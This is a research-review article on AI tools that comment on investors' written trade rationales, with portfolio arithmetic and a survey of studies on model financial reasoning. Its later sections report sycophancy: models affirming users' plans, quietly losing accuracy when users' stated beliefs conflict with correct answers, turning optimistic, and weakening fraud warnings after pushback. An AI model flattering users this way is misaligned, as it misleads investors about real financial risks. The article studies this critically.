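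In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as leg length. At random moments, some participants had to explain the estimate they had just made. This changed neither their accuracy nor their method, but it made them less confident in the estimates they explained. By contrast, Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999) cite research in which people who analyzed their reasons for acting predicted their own behaviour less accurately but more confidently. Isler's participants, unlike Hoffmann's, could still change an answer while explaining it, which may be one reason only Isler's improved. An investment platform should probably ask for reasons while the trade is still easy to change.

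In a study of investment decisions that Tetlock co-authored, people accountable for their process put less money into investments that had nearly failed, and more into those that had nearly succeeded, than people accountable only for results. *Experimental evidence on project choice and accountability* reports that, in a laboratory experiment, accountability made people less likely to choose the project with the higher return and higher risk. Choosing less risk would suit the cautious 40-year-old in the ExtendAI experiment, but a 25-year-old saving for retirement could miss out on a good deal of growth.

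In *Investment Transparency and the Disposition Effect*, Danbolt, Eshraghi and Lukas studied customers of a European social trading platform and found that the disposition effect was about 35% smaller when trades and holdings were public. Letting other people see one's trades is different from having to write down the reasons for them, so the result may not apply to a rationale that only a model reads.

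This research supports asking people for their reasons as a way to make them check facts and arithmetic. It gives much less evidence that writing corrects emotional biases.

### When to ask

Interviews from the ExtendAI experiment suggest that feedback helps most while a plan is unfinished. Reicherts and colleagues let participants decide how far to develop their plans before submitting them. Those who were still undecided said they benefited from the feedback. One had been unsure about investing in three emerging sectors and saw the problem "even more clearly" after reading it.

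Participants who had already worked out a plan tended to defend it. One described treating the feedback as "noise", then admitted that "you just want to believe in your belief". Another looked for sentences that confirmed their strategy. These participants may also have had better plans, leaving the model less to add. Participants were not randomly assigned to submit early or late, so the interviews cannot separate the two explanations.

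A platform could ask investors for a draft before they have settled on amounts. They would write what the money is for, which funds look attractive and what is still unclear. But the model would then have less to comment on and may offer its own suggestions instead, which brings back the problem of people fixating on the AI's idea.

A chatbot that only asks questions can start even earlier. Reicherts, Park and Rogers (2022) explored this in *Extending Chatbots to Probe Users*, with a chatbot that asked people probing questions as they made investment decisions. The questions depended on the context, and the chatbot left the analysis to the user. Reicherts and colleagues cite it as an example of more restrained help, not as evidence of better portfolios. If an investor has named only a technology fund, the chatbot might usefully ask what other technology shares they own. The answer would improve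 the rationale without the chatbot proposing a trade.

### One text box or a line for each trade

ExtendAI had a single large text field. Some participants found typing everything out "just annoying" or cumbersome, and one had to keep checking whether the text mentioned every intended trade. Another wanted to explain one ETF at a time. A third suggested making a "pseudo trade" on screen, adding one line of reasoning and then getting feedback.

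The mock trade gives the software exact funds and amounts, so it does not have to work them out from prose. It would probably save time too. In the experiment by Isler and colleagues, each explanation added about 43 seconds. At that rate, the average ExtendAI user, who made 5.2 trades, would need just under four minutes to explain them, compared with the 8.4 minutes they spent on the full rationale. This estimate is rough because explaining a fund is harder than explaining the answer to a riddle.

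Free text is better for recording reasons that connect several trades. One participant pointed out that words can capture combinations and dependencies, such as a link between emerging trends in healthcare. A separate line for each trade can hide these connections. An investor might give a sensible reason for each of three funds without noticing that all three depend on the same American companies.

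The most promising layout is a list of mock trades with one line for the reason behind each, followed by a short field for how the trades fit together. Nobody has compared this layout with ExtendAI's text box. The line should appear only for funds the investor intends to trade, because asking about every fund on the platform would resemble the exhaustive evaluation that led students to make worse course choices.

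### Minimum entries

ExtendAI required at least two ETFs and a reason for choosing them. If either was missing, the model was instructed to ask for it instead of giving feedback.

Requiring a reason is sensible, since otherwise the model can comment only on the list of funds. Requiring two funds suited an experiment about diversification but would be a poor rule for a real platform. An investor may want to put everything into one global fund, which can hold thousands of companies, or may only want to sell. A better minimum is one reason and one intended trade, which can be a sale.

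The minimum length does not guarantee a thoughtful answer, since "Because of the healthcare boom" satisfies it. Requiring more text might help, but the question's difficulty seems to matter more than the answer's length. Isler and colleagues asked one group to write four sentences about a time when careful reasoning had served them well, and 21% of the people recruited to that group did not finish the study, compared with 4% in a group that wrote four sentences about any object they liked. "Why this fund, and why now?" is probably easier to answer than "Describe your investment strategy."

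Asking what would make the investor sell may also be worth the extra effort. In a laboratory experiment, Ploner (2017) found that the disposition effect reversed when people planned their choices in advance for different outcomes. A reversal can also be a problem, because a long-term investor should not necessarily sell every fund that falls. The investor's answer should therefore name a change in circumstances, such as needing the money sooner, as well as any price at which they would sell.

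### One round or several

ExtendAI's limit of one request per step gave the researchers a clear contrast between the two assistants and encouraged people to think before submitting. It also prevented people from getting feedback on a corrected plan. An investor who cut a technology fund and bought an overlapping one instead would not have learned of the mistake.

Reicherts and colleagues suggest that future work study conversations with several turns. More turns would let people begin with a rough idea, but each turn takes time and gives a sycophantic model another chance to agree. Repetition also doesn't seem to remove the distortion that writing reasons causes. Wilson and colleagues mention a study in which people who analyzed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who analyzed them once.

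Two rounds of feedback are a reasonable compromise. The AI first comments on a short draft of the investor's reasons, then checks the revised trades. The second round should be optional, because the extra time may be acceptable for someone investing a year's savings but is hard to justify for a monthly purchase of the same fund.

### People who cannot explain their reasons

Even some experienced ExtendAI users had reasons they could not express. One "had a hard time describing why I'm doing things". Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) note that beginners may also lack the vocabulary.

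A good choice can come with a poor explanation. Beauvais (2024) asked people to justify their answers to three kinds of reasoning problem. In two of the three, people who reached the correct answer by quick intuition gave a sound justification less often than those who reached it by deliberating. A model that scores a plan by how well it is written would therefore mark down some good decisions and might approve fluently explained bad ones.

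One ExtendAI participant suggested that the software could help users work out what to write. A list of common reasons would be quick to use, but people may tick a plausible reason that played no part in their decision. A list that includes "long-term growth trend" but omits "low cost" may also push them toward certain funds. Open questions in plain language, such as "When will you need this money?" or "What do you already own that is similar?", carry less of this risk.

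It may be better not to ask investors to explain their attitude to risk. Wilson and colleagues report that focusing on a feeling without trying to explain it does not disrupt people's attitudes the way analyzing reasons does. A platform could ask how an investor would feel if $10,000 became $7,000 within a year and accept the answer without a justification. Investors who cannot or do not want to write an answer should be able to enter "I don't know" and receive comments only on their holdings and planned trades.

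## What the feedback should address

A feedback tool needs rules for what the model should comment on. In a preliminary study, Reicherts and colleagues tested drafts of ExtendAI's system prompt on rationales from ten people. They chose to have the model comment on diversification, the balance of return and risk, volatility, and overlap between the regions and sectors of the planned purchases. The model also had to respond to every point in the rationale and judge the plan against the investor profile. These rules are sensible, but in the only ExtendAI reply the researchers published, the model covered nearly all of them without calculating anything.

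### Why ExtendAI's rules make sense

The model should respond to each reason the investor gives because people tend to dismiss comments that miss their point. Some participants chose funds by predicting how the latest news would move prices. ExtendAI's instructions covered only diversification and long-term prospects, so its comments did not help with those predictions. These participants often found the feedback "too general, too plain" and ignored its comments on diversification, even though those may well have been correct.

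The other comments, including those on the balance of return and risk, should be based on the investor profile. ExtendAI's prompt instructed the model to assess that balance using its own knowledge of the funds' returns and volatility alongside the data supplied. This is risky because figures from the model's training may be years old, and the investor cannot see which figures came from there.

Diversification, volatility and overlap belong together because correlation links them, and the formula for two funds extends to any number. If fund i has weight wᵢ and volatility σᵢ, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between funds i and j, the volatility of the whole portfolio is

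√(Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ σᵢ σⱼ ρᵢⱼ),

where the sums run over every pair of funds, including each fund paired with itself. Take five funds of equal size, each with a volatility of 20%. If they are uncorrelated, the portfolio has a volatility of 8.9%. If every pair has a correlation of 0.7, the result is 17.4%, so the four extra funds remove little of the risk. Comments on each fund's own volatility would be identical in both cases.

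Overlap is one cause of high correlation, and probably the easiest to explain to an investor. A simple way to measure it is to take the smaller of the two weights for each company that both funds hold, then add these up. A company that makes up 15% of one fund and 7% of the other adds 7 percentage points to the overlap. Pointing out overlap may help investors who overlook correlation, a habit researchers call correlation neglect.

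### Fees, position size, outside holdings and news

ExtendAI's prompt does not mention fees, although investors can know a fund's fee in advance and cannot know its return. Suppose a themed fund charges 0.40% a year, a broad fund charges 0.05%, and both earn 5% before fees. After ten years, $6,000 invested in the themed fund would have grown by about $320 less. The feedback should spend a sentence on that difference, but give more attention to the risk of losing thousands of dollars if one industry slumps. Fees matter most when the plan includes a dominated product, such as the costlier of two funds that follow the same index.

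The prompt does not ask the model to work out what share of the portfolio each position makes up. Whether a risky fund is a problem depends largely on that share. If a clean-energy fund fell by half, an investor with 2% of their portfolio in it would lose 1% of the portfolio, while one with 20% in it would lose 10%.

In the experiment, ExtendAI received a list of the investor's holdings on the platform, and the investor had no others. A real investor may also have a workplace pension, a savings account or shares in an employer. The feedback should include a question about these, or at least a note that its figures cover a single account.

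When an investor's reason rests on recent news, the model should ask what the investor expects that current prices do not already reflect. Even if the "AI boom" is real, a technology fund may be a poor purchase, because other investors have read the same news and may already have pushed up the price. The model should not respond with its own forecast. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity every month for ten months which of 35 Spanish shares would beat the market index. The models classified about 55% of the shares correctly with a simple question and 58% with detailed instructions, not much better than guessing.

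### The plan of participant RE-05

RE-05, the participant who wanted a technology fund because of the AI boom, was a 32-year-old founder with seven years' experience of ETFs. RE-05 planned to put $2,000 each into technology, clean energy and healthcare funds because of a "boom" in each. Another $2,000 would go into an emerging-markets fund and $2,180 into a fund of large US companies, "to diversify across more sectors". The three themed funds would therefore receive $6,000 of the $10,180 total, or 59%.

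The next table shows how the funds' holdings could change that picture. The amounts come from RE-05's plan, but the percentages for each fund's holdings are illustrative round numbers.

| Planned purchase | Amount | Share of plan | Technology companies in the fund | US companies in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology fund | $2,000 | 19.6% | 100% ($2,000) | 80% ($1,600) |
| Clean-energy fund | $2,000 | 19.6% | 0% | 20% ($400) |
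| Healthcare fund | $2,000 | 19.6% | 0% | 70% ($1,400) |
| Emerging-markets fund | $2,000 | 19.6% | 25% ($500) | 0% |
| US large-company fund | $2,180 | 21.4% | 30% ($654) | 100% ($2,180) |
| Whole plan | $10,180 | 100% | 31% ($3,154) | 55% ($5,580) |

On these figures, RE-05 would have 31% of the new money in technology, although the technology fund accounts for only 20%. More than a third of the technology holdings would come from the two funds that RE-05 chose in order to diversify. If a single company made up 15% of the technology fund and 7% of the US fund, the plan would put about $450 into that company.

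The US share is less of a concern. *Biased echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann) uses a global share fund as its benchmark, and American companies make up 59% of that fund. They would make up 55% of the plan, slightly less than their share of the world market. A warning that one of the funds holds mostly American companies can therefore be true without pointing to a problem in the plan.

These percentages cover only the new purchases. RE-05 used ExtendAI in the last step of the experiment, after receiving $20,000 in the two earlier steps. If RE-05 had put all of that into other funds and its value had not changed, the three themed funds would make up about 20% of the whole portfolio instead of 59%. If the earlier money was also in themed funds, the concentration in such funds would be much higher. Reicherts and colleagues did not publish RE-05's other holdings, except that they included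 the US fund, but the model had the list.

The model's reply called the clean-energy fund "a great choice" and the US fund "a solid choice", and credited RE-05 with "a good understanding of current market trends". It warned about concentration several times and noted that RE-05 already held the US fund, but it gave no figures, so RE-05 could not tell whether the concentration was slight or severe. It commented on every fund but did not address the main reason for buying three of them, the supposed booms. It also warned that the healthcare fund leaned toward American companies but did not calculate the US share of the plan.

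Participant RE-05 later described the feedback as "confirmation that you have the right thoughts". Another participant complained that ExtendAI had offered no new idea "or even some numbers". The prompt may partly explain this, since it specified a summary of "strengths and concerns" but no calculations.

### A better comment

With the illustrative holdings from the table, the model could have written this:

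> You plan to put $6,000 of this $10,180 (59%) into three funds that each depend on one industry. Your reason is that all three industries are booming. Other investors know about the booms too, so share prices may already reflect them. What do you expect over the next ten years that other investors don't? You chose the emerging-markets and US funds to spread your money over more sectors. They add other industries, but they also hold technology companies. Together with the technology fund, they would give you about $3,150 in technology shares, or 31% of the plan. Do you want that much? If the clean-energy fund lost half its value, you would lose $1,000, or about 10% of this money. Your profile describes you as rather cautious. Would you keep the fund after such a loss? These figures cover only your new purchases. Your existing funds, a pension or shares in your employer could reduce or increase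 this concentration.

This comment addresses both of RE-05's reasons and shows how large each problem is. It doesn't name a product to buy, and the investor can answer every question without changing the plan. In a working tool, the model would have the existing holdings and could replace the last paragraph with figures for the whole portfolio. The wording would also need to suit the investor's level of knowledge. Nobody has tested whether comments with figures lead to better portfolios than comments like ExtendAI's, so the support for them comes from the arithmetic and the complaints of a few participants.

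### How well models reason about investments

Most tests of models' investment reasoning evaluate their recommendations, probably because a portfolio is easier to score than a comment. These tests are still relevant to feedback, because a model that overlooks a client's circumstances when choosing funds may also overlook them when commenting on a plan.

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave 1,000 invented client profiles and a menu of 20 products to GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4. Age, income, savings and other facts varied almost independently across the profiles. Ross and Lo then fitted a simpler statistical model to predict the models' allocations from those facts. For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Age and time horizon accounted for far less, and income for very little. The full-sized GPT-5.4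 used the facts more evenly than its smaller versions.

Ross and Lo also required the models to search the web before answering. Searching made GPT-4o's allocations to cash depend on more facts about the client, but its allocations to shares depended even more heavily on a few. With search, all three versions of GPT-5.4 gave different clients more similar portfolios.

Newer models still react strongly to the risk question. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested seven models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.7, and Mistral Large 4. They used profiles of 800 real households that had answered the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009, and changed only that answer in each profile. The recommended share of stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, compared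 with 0.6 to 4.2 points when they repeated a prompt unchanged.

Advice should respond somewhat to the client's attitude to risk, and part of the change between the two years was probably genuine, because the 2008 financial crisis fell between them. But people also answer such questions inconsistently. In a second sample, which answered six months apart with no crisis in between, the advice changed about as much. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any of 100 clients who answered 0 on a scale from 0 to 10, whatever their age, wealth or horizon.

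Bakshi and colleagues tried two remedies relevant to feedback. Telling the models in the prompt that the risk answer is unreliable made most of them steadier, but it also raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who refused all risk. A clarifying question worked better. When a client's answer differed by one level from the previous one, advice moved by an average of 33.5 points. If the model first asked about the difference and the client said the new answer was a mistake, the movement fell to 1.9 points. If the client confirmed the change, the models followed it. The replies were scripted and perfectly clear, so the question would probably work less well in real conversations. The result still supports asking a cautious investor about a risky plan instead of assuming that either the profile or the plan is wrong.

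Studies of the portfolios that AI models recommend seem to conflict. Winder and colleagues used 270 prompts to ask ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and appetite for risk. The models put more than 93% of the money for shares into American companies, and over half of the recommended investments were individual shares or actively managed funds. Fees were also higher than the world fund's. They found similar problems in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, the portfolios from ChatGPT and Gemini did not have significantly worse Sharpe ratios than the benchmark over the next 18 months, when technology shares did well.

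Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, reached a more favourable conclusion about GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They had 1,000 American adults write their own requests for advice, then simulated what would happen to people who followed the answers throughout their lives. More than 99% would own shares, mostly through diversified funds, with only a few percent in individual shares, gold or cryptocurrency. The advice relied on simple rules of thumb, though, and let portfolios drift with the market instead of rebalancing them. More detailed prompts reduced the reliance on rules of thumb but did not fix the lack of rebalancing.

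The two studies used different models and different standards. Choukhmane and colleagues compared the advice with economic theory and with what people already do, which for many is to hold no shares, while Winder and colleagues compared it with a fund that holds nearly everything. The two results are compatible because advice can improve on most people's habits and still be too concentrated.

Winder and colleagues also give some evidence that a prompt should list several risks by name. When the user asked to pay no management fees, ChatGPT's recommendations became only slightly cheaper. A request to avoid poor diversification, concentration and active management cut the American share to about 80% and reduced fees and active investments. The portfolios were still more concentrated and expensive than the benchmark, so naming risks in the prompt helps but does not guarantee good advice.

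Irrelevant details can also affect a model's choices. In *AI Financial Advice*, GPT-5.2 gave somewhat different advice on the same question depending on whether the user was labelled a man or a woman. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed images to eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, before they chose between a bond and a stock. The images, such as a sports team losing, had no bearing on the payoffs. The bond always paid $3. A good stock paid $10 three times in four and otherwise lost $10, while a bad stock had the opposite odds. If the stock is good with probability p, its expected payoff is

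5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5,

which exceeds $3 only when p is above 0.8.

The models estimated the probability p accurately whatever image they saw, but chose the stock more often after cheerful images. Zheng puts the effect at 16.8 percentage points across the range of images, though it was weaker in the GPT-5 family. Telling the models to base the choice only on their own probability estimate did not eliminate the mismatch between estimates and choices.

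This was a simple game with pictures, unlike a written rationale. But an investor's enthusiasm might similarly lead a model to rate a plan too highly, even when it states the risks correctly. Checking the facts in a comment would not reveal this error.

Errors in facts and calculations are also common enough to matter. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found that models took figures from the wrong company, combined earnings from one year with a share price from another, and calculated a weighted score as 0.71 instead of 0.56. Some models acknowledged a mistake but kept using the wrong number. These errors became rarer between April 2025 and January 2026 but did not disappear. The researchers' list shows what to check for, but they gave no error rates.

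*BizFinBench.v2* (2026) also found that models fail in different ways. Among 500 errors sampled from each model, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 most often failed to combine information properly, while Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher share of errors in precise calculation. These are shares of each model's own errors, so we can't tell from them which model made the most. All four are well behind the newest models.

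### What ordinary code should calculate

Ordinary code can do the arithmetic exactly and get the same result every time, which leaves the model to interpret the investor's reasons. The checklist below divides the work between them.

| Topic | What code calculates | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Each stated reason | Which planned trades have no reason attached | Whether the reason supports that particular fund |
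| Investor profile | Whether the money is due before the end of the horizon | A question if the plan and the profile conflict |
| Diversification and overlap | Share of the portfolio in each sector, country and company | Which of the investor's reasons the overlap weakens |
| Return, risk and volatility | Volatility of the whole portfolio, with correlations | What that could mean in a bad year |
| Position size | Weight of each fund before and after the trades, and the loss if it halves | Whether the investor could accept that loss |
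| Fees | Yearly cost in dollars and the total over the horizon | What the investor gets for any extra cost |
| Holdings elsewhere | New totals, once the investor enters the amounts | A question about pensions, savings and employer shares |
| Recent news | The fund's return before and since the news | A question about what prices already reflect |

The model should not write about all eight topics every time. Code can apply fixed limits, such as flagging any single company above 10% of the portfolio, and pass the model only the figures that exceed them. The operator has to choose those limits, and reasonable advisers would disagree about them. But because a fixed limit does not change with the tone of the rationale, it addresses the problem that Zheng found.

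The accuracy gained from this division depends on the model and the calculations. In *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026), Mistral-7B, a small open model, got 29% of 100 financial calculations right. GPT-5 got 98% of 50 such problems right. Python code necessarily scored 100%, because the researchers had used Python to produce the correct answers.

Longer calculations with special rules are harder. Parekh, Tiwari and Saxena (2026), in *CIFQA*, built a system for questions about fixed deposits, which pay a set rate of interest for a set period. A language model identifies the amounts and conditions, and code does the calculation. The system answered 95.5% of the calculation questions correctly. Although it used a fairly small open model, it beat GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when these answered directly, even when they were given the formulas and rates. Portfolio weights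 are simpler to calculate than interest over leap years, so code would probably help less there, but it would still add almost no expense.

A model's general reputation in finance does not justify skipping this step. *Constructing a Portfolio Optimization Benchmark Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) points out that tests of reading and retrieval reveal little about quantitative reasoning.

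Code cannot correct bad inputs. If the model misreads $2,000 as $20,000, every later figure will be wrong. This is another reason to let investors enter mock trades instead of extracting the amounts from prose. The fund data must also be correct. When Rajpurohit and colleagues asked their system about Nvidia's revenue, it returned figures for AMD, another chipmaker. The answer passed the automatic check because the numbers matched the data the model had received.

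In a separate test, the researchers changed one figure in the evidence the model read. Checking against the altered evidence caught 35% of the resulting errors, while checking against the original document caught 77%. A feedback tool should therefore compare each fund's identity, holdings and fee with a current file from the fund provider, and show the investor the file's date.

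## Correcting errors without endorsing them

Accurate fund data does not settle how a model should respond when an investor's reason is wrong. Suppose someone writes, "Trading is free here because there is no commission." The model could call this false, since traders still pay the difference between buying and selling prices. It could also discuss the idea without taking a side, or ignore it and comment only on the fund.

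In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) compared correction with neutral discussion. Correction greatly weakened people's belief in financial misconceptions. Neutral discussion had no measurable effect on average, and it left more people surer of the error than they had been.

### Three experiments on financial misconceptions

In all three experiments, American adults with full-time jobs rated ten statements about investing from −100 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). All ten were common misconceptions, such as "Better-run companies are always better stocks to buy", but the participants did not know this. Each person then saw the statement they had endorsed most strongly. Those who would use the chatbot explained in writing why they found it convincing, and GPT-4o responded to the explanation. Afterward, everyone rated the statement again. This procedure resembles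 feedback on an investor's rationale, except that people defended a general belief instead of a planned trade.

For the main comparison, the researchers randomly divided 785 people into four groups. In the table, "entrenched" means a person moved at least five points further toward the misconception.

| Group | Change in belief, compared with the distractor group | Entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o told to persuade them of the opposite | −49 points | 8% |
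| GPT-4o told to discuss the belief and stay neutral | +2 points (not significant) | 27.6% |
| Wrote down their reasons, without AI | +1 point (not significant) | 20% |
| Distractor task (defining financial terms) | – | 10.8% |

The distractor group is needed because people tend to give a milder answer when they rate their most extreme opinion a second time. The fitted results imply that belief in this group fell by about 10 points on the 200-point scale with no intervention. Belief fell by 49 points more in the group that received correction. Participants had started at about 56 on average, so correction left them near zero, unsure of the statement but not opposed to it.

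Correction had the largest effect on the strongest beliefs. The researchers estimated that it lowered belief by about 26 points for someone who started at 20 and by about 68 points for someone who started at 90.

Neutral discussion increased entrenchment at every cut-off tested, from 1 point to 20, but an operator who measured only average belief would miss this harm. The average was about the same as in the distractor group, probably because the discussion pushed some people toward the misconception and others away from it.

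In another experiment, the researchers checked whether a chat softens any strong opinion. Participants discussed both a misconception and a neutral statement, such as "Cats are better pets than dogs." Belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in the neutral statement. After the researchers adjusted for how strongly people had held each view, the difference was about 18 points and only just statistically significant.

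The correction was still detectable ten days later, although only 114 of 278 people returned for the follow-up. Those who returned resembled those who didn't in age, gender, education, income and financial literacy, but people who had found the chatbot convincing may still have been more willing to come back.

The remaining experiment varied how technical the model's arguments were. Participants rated their financial knowledge on a seven-step scale, and the model wrote at their level, well above it or well below it. The simplest version avoided even words like "stock" and "investment", while the most advanced used graduate-level terms. Belief fell by 54 points with matched arguments, by about 26 with arguments below the participant's level and by about 67 with arguments above it. The difference between the matched and above-level results was not significant. People who received the simple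 arguments also rated the AI as less competent and less convincing.

### How the exclusions affect the results

Ross and colleagues kept 76% of the correction group for their analysis, compared with 95% to 99% of the other three groups. Most of the gap comes from a rule that participants had to send at least three relevant messages, which removed 41 of the 185 people in the correction group who had passed the other checks. They applied the rule only to this group because only this group had a conversation of several turns.

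Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but excluding people because of what they do afterward can make the groups differ again. Someone who finds the chatbot boring or resents its arguments may stop replying and keep the belief. If such people are excluded, the correction group is left with those more willing to listen, and the average correction looks larger than an operator would see among all users.

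Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. If the 41 excluded people changed no more than the distractor group did, the average effect across all 185 would be

49 × 144 / 185 ≈ 38 points.

If all 41 of those excluded had moved to complete agreement with the misconception, the average effect would still be about 26 points. The exclusions could therefore account for a good part of the correction, but not all of it.

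The finding that correction avoids entrenchment is less certain. About 12 of the 144 people who stayed in the analysis became more convinced of the misconception. If all 41 excluded people had too, the rate would be 29%, about the same as after neutral discussion. This assumption is extreme, but people who stop answering a chatbot that contradicts them may well be the ones who become more convinced. The finding of higher entrenchment after neutral discussion does not have this weakness, since nearly everyone in the groups involved stayed in the analysis.

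The exclusions are a bigger problem for the experiment that varied how technical the arguments were. Only 44% of the people who received matched arguments remained, compared with 71% for advanced arguments and 80% for simple ones. If the people removed by the three-message rule had not changed their beliefs, the average corrections would be about 25 points for matched arguments, 49 for advanced ones and 22 for simple ones. Matched arguments would then have almost no advantage over simple ones.

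The groups in that experiment also contained different kinds of people. A mismatch had to be at least three steps, so only people in the upper part of the scale could receive arguments well below their level, and only people in the lower part could receive arguments well above it. This difference could explain some of the pattern, because less knowledgeable people changed their minds more in the experiment with neutral statements. An operator should still avoid talking down to investors, if only because they dislike it, but there is little evidence that adjusting the language to each person improves correction.

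### What the experiments leave open

The experiments measured only stated beliefs, and nobody in them bought or sold anything. A participant who has just heard an argument against a statement may lower their rating of it to be agreeable, and go on investing as before. Even someone who really stops believing that analysts' "buy" ratings predict good returns may keep the shares they bought because of one.

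The two chatbots in the main comparison differed in more than their aim. The correcting model received arguments from finance professors and could use them over several turns. The neutral model had no expert arguments and was instructed not to change the person's mind "in any particular direction". Ross and colleagues conclude that corrective intent is necessary, but the professors' arguments or the longer conversation may have caused part of the effect. A third chatbot with the arguments but no instruction to persuade would help separate these explanations.

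For the same reason, the neutral model does not represent an ordinary chatbot well, since an ordinary chatbot can disagree. It also differs from ExtendAI, whose prompt asked for a "critical financial advisor". The researchers used only GPT-4o, a 2024 model. When they asked it five times to rate each misconception, its answers varied, and on average it agreed with several of the misconceptions. A newer model that recognized the errors more reliably might correct them without special instructions.

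### Investors who look for confirmation

Ross and colleagues suggest that a model that discusses a belief without challenging it may make the belief seem reasonable. They could not test this explanation, but other research shows people using AI to confirm what they already think.

*The Double-Edged Mind*, by Damm, Bauer, Hett and Pelizzon, reports the experiment in which people with a chatbot entered the stock market more often than those with a search engine or no extra source. According to LeCompte's *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research* (2026), participants first chose between a standard ETF, a similar fund with environmental and social criteria, and cash, knowing only the names. They could then use any source they had been assigned and choose again. The chatbot seems to have drawn people into the market by making investing look easier and giving them more confidence.

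The researchers also induced beliefs in participants and found that the chatbot helped people confirm and strengthen them. Even an unbiased chatbot could have this effect, because users could word their questions so that it agreed. A chatbot that gives a hesitant saver the confidence to buy a first fund can therefore also make an investor more confident in a mistaken belief.

When a tool comments on a user's rationale, the user has less control over the question it answers, but the rationale can be one-sided. ExtendAI users sometimes read the comments for confirmation, and one recognized the risk, saying that if the assistant confirmed the thought, "then I will be overconfident". Reicherts and colleagues did not measure whether users who looked for confirmation made worse trades.

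Warning users about this habit may not be enough. Leung and Urminsky (2025) found in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* that people's narrow searches tended to confirm their existing beliefs, on Google and with ChatGPT. Prompting users to correct for this themselves had limited success, but changing the search engine or chatbot to give broader answers encouraged them to update their beliefs. If an investor writes only about rising demand for batteries, the feedback should also cover how high battery companies' share prices already are, even though the investor did not ask.

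### Sycophancy in financial feedback

Models tend to side with the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. But they studied personal conflicts, where it is often harder to tell who is right than in a question about a fund's fee.

*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on financial questions with known answers. When a user simply rejected the model's answer, most models lost little accuracy. They lost far more when the prompt contained personal beliefs and preferences that the researchers had written to conflict with the correct answer. On one set of questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 87% to 49% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 24%. The models' responses usually did not mention that the personal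 information had influenced them.

A written rationale contains the same kind of information. When Zhao and colleagues had another model filter out the biasing information first, GPT-5.2 recovered to 67% and Gemini 3 Pro to 61%. A feedback tool could go further by checking each factual claim in a separate request that leaves out the investor's opinions and profile. The tool would include the profile only when asking the model to judge whether the plan suits the investor.

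AI feedback can be biased toward optimism as well as agreement. Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?*, had a model reply to investors' posts on the Reddit forum r/wallstreetbets and compared its replies with those of human users. They estimated how likely a price rise seemed after each reply, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human replies lowered the score by 0.23 on average, while the AI's raised it by 0.03. The AI was more optimistic than the humans even when the original post predicted a fall, so it was not merely agreeing with the poster.

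Telling the model to answer as a professional investor removed only about 14% of the gap. But Balasubramaniam and colleagues used a small model from 2023, and commenters on that forum may be unusually harsh. The result is a reason to test a feedback tool on pessimistic plans as well as enthusiastic ones, but it doesn't measure how optimistic current models are.

The role a prompt gives a model can greatly affect how often it agrees with users. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that, on one set of topics, a model agreed with users 93% of the time when prompted to act as a casual friend and 2% of the time when prompted for an expert's honest assessment. In the expert role, the model mostly declined to endorse either side. A serious tone may stop a model from praising a bad reason but not lead it to correct the error.

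Even a sycophantic chatbot can improve decisions if it also supplies useful information. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann found that 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's initial leaning. Even so, the chats narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations and reduced errors on tasks with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chats would push people further apart.

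Conlon and Schwardmann then also instructed the chatbot to help users feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. The supportive share rose to 77%, and the chatbot no longer brought people's choices measurably closer together. A platform that tells its model to be encouraging could lose much of the benefit.

Differences in study design help reconcile these results with those of Ross and colleagues. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants faced unfamiliar problems, often with facts or arguments they had not considered, and used an ordinary chatbot that had not been told to stay neutral. Ross and colleagues selected each person's strongest misconception and told the model discussing it not to change it. A model that is allowed to raise objections can help people even if it flatters them, but one that must avoid objections can do little to help someone who is wrong.

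Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more certain of their choices both on tasks with a correct answer and on tasks without one, so greater certainty is a poor sign of success.

### Why models warned about fraud

Powdthavee found much less sycophancy when the error was dangerous and obvious. In 3,360 conversations, seven models assessed investments that ranged from an S&P 500 fund to outright frauds. Half the users were neutral and asked for an honest assessment, and the other half were already enthusiastic. Powdthavee scored the strength of the models' warnings from 0 to 5. Warnings about the frauds averaged 4.57 for neutral users and 4.64 for enthusiastic ones, so enthusiasm did not weaken them.

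The simulated users then pushed back, for instance by claiming to have done their research. The models switched to endorsing an investment in only 9 of 3,350 observations, but some weakened their warnings. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by an average of 2.33 points after the first objection, while those from the Claude and Gemini models became slightly stronger.

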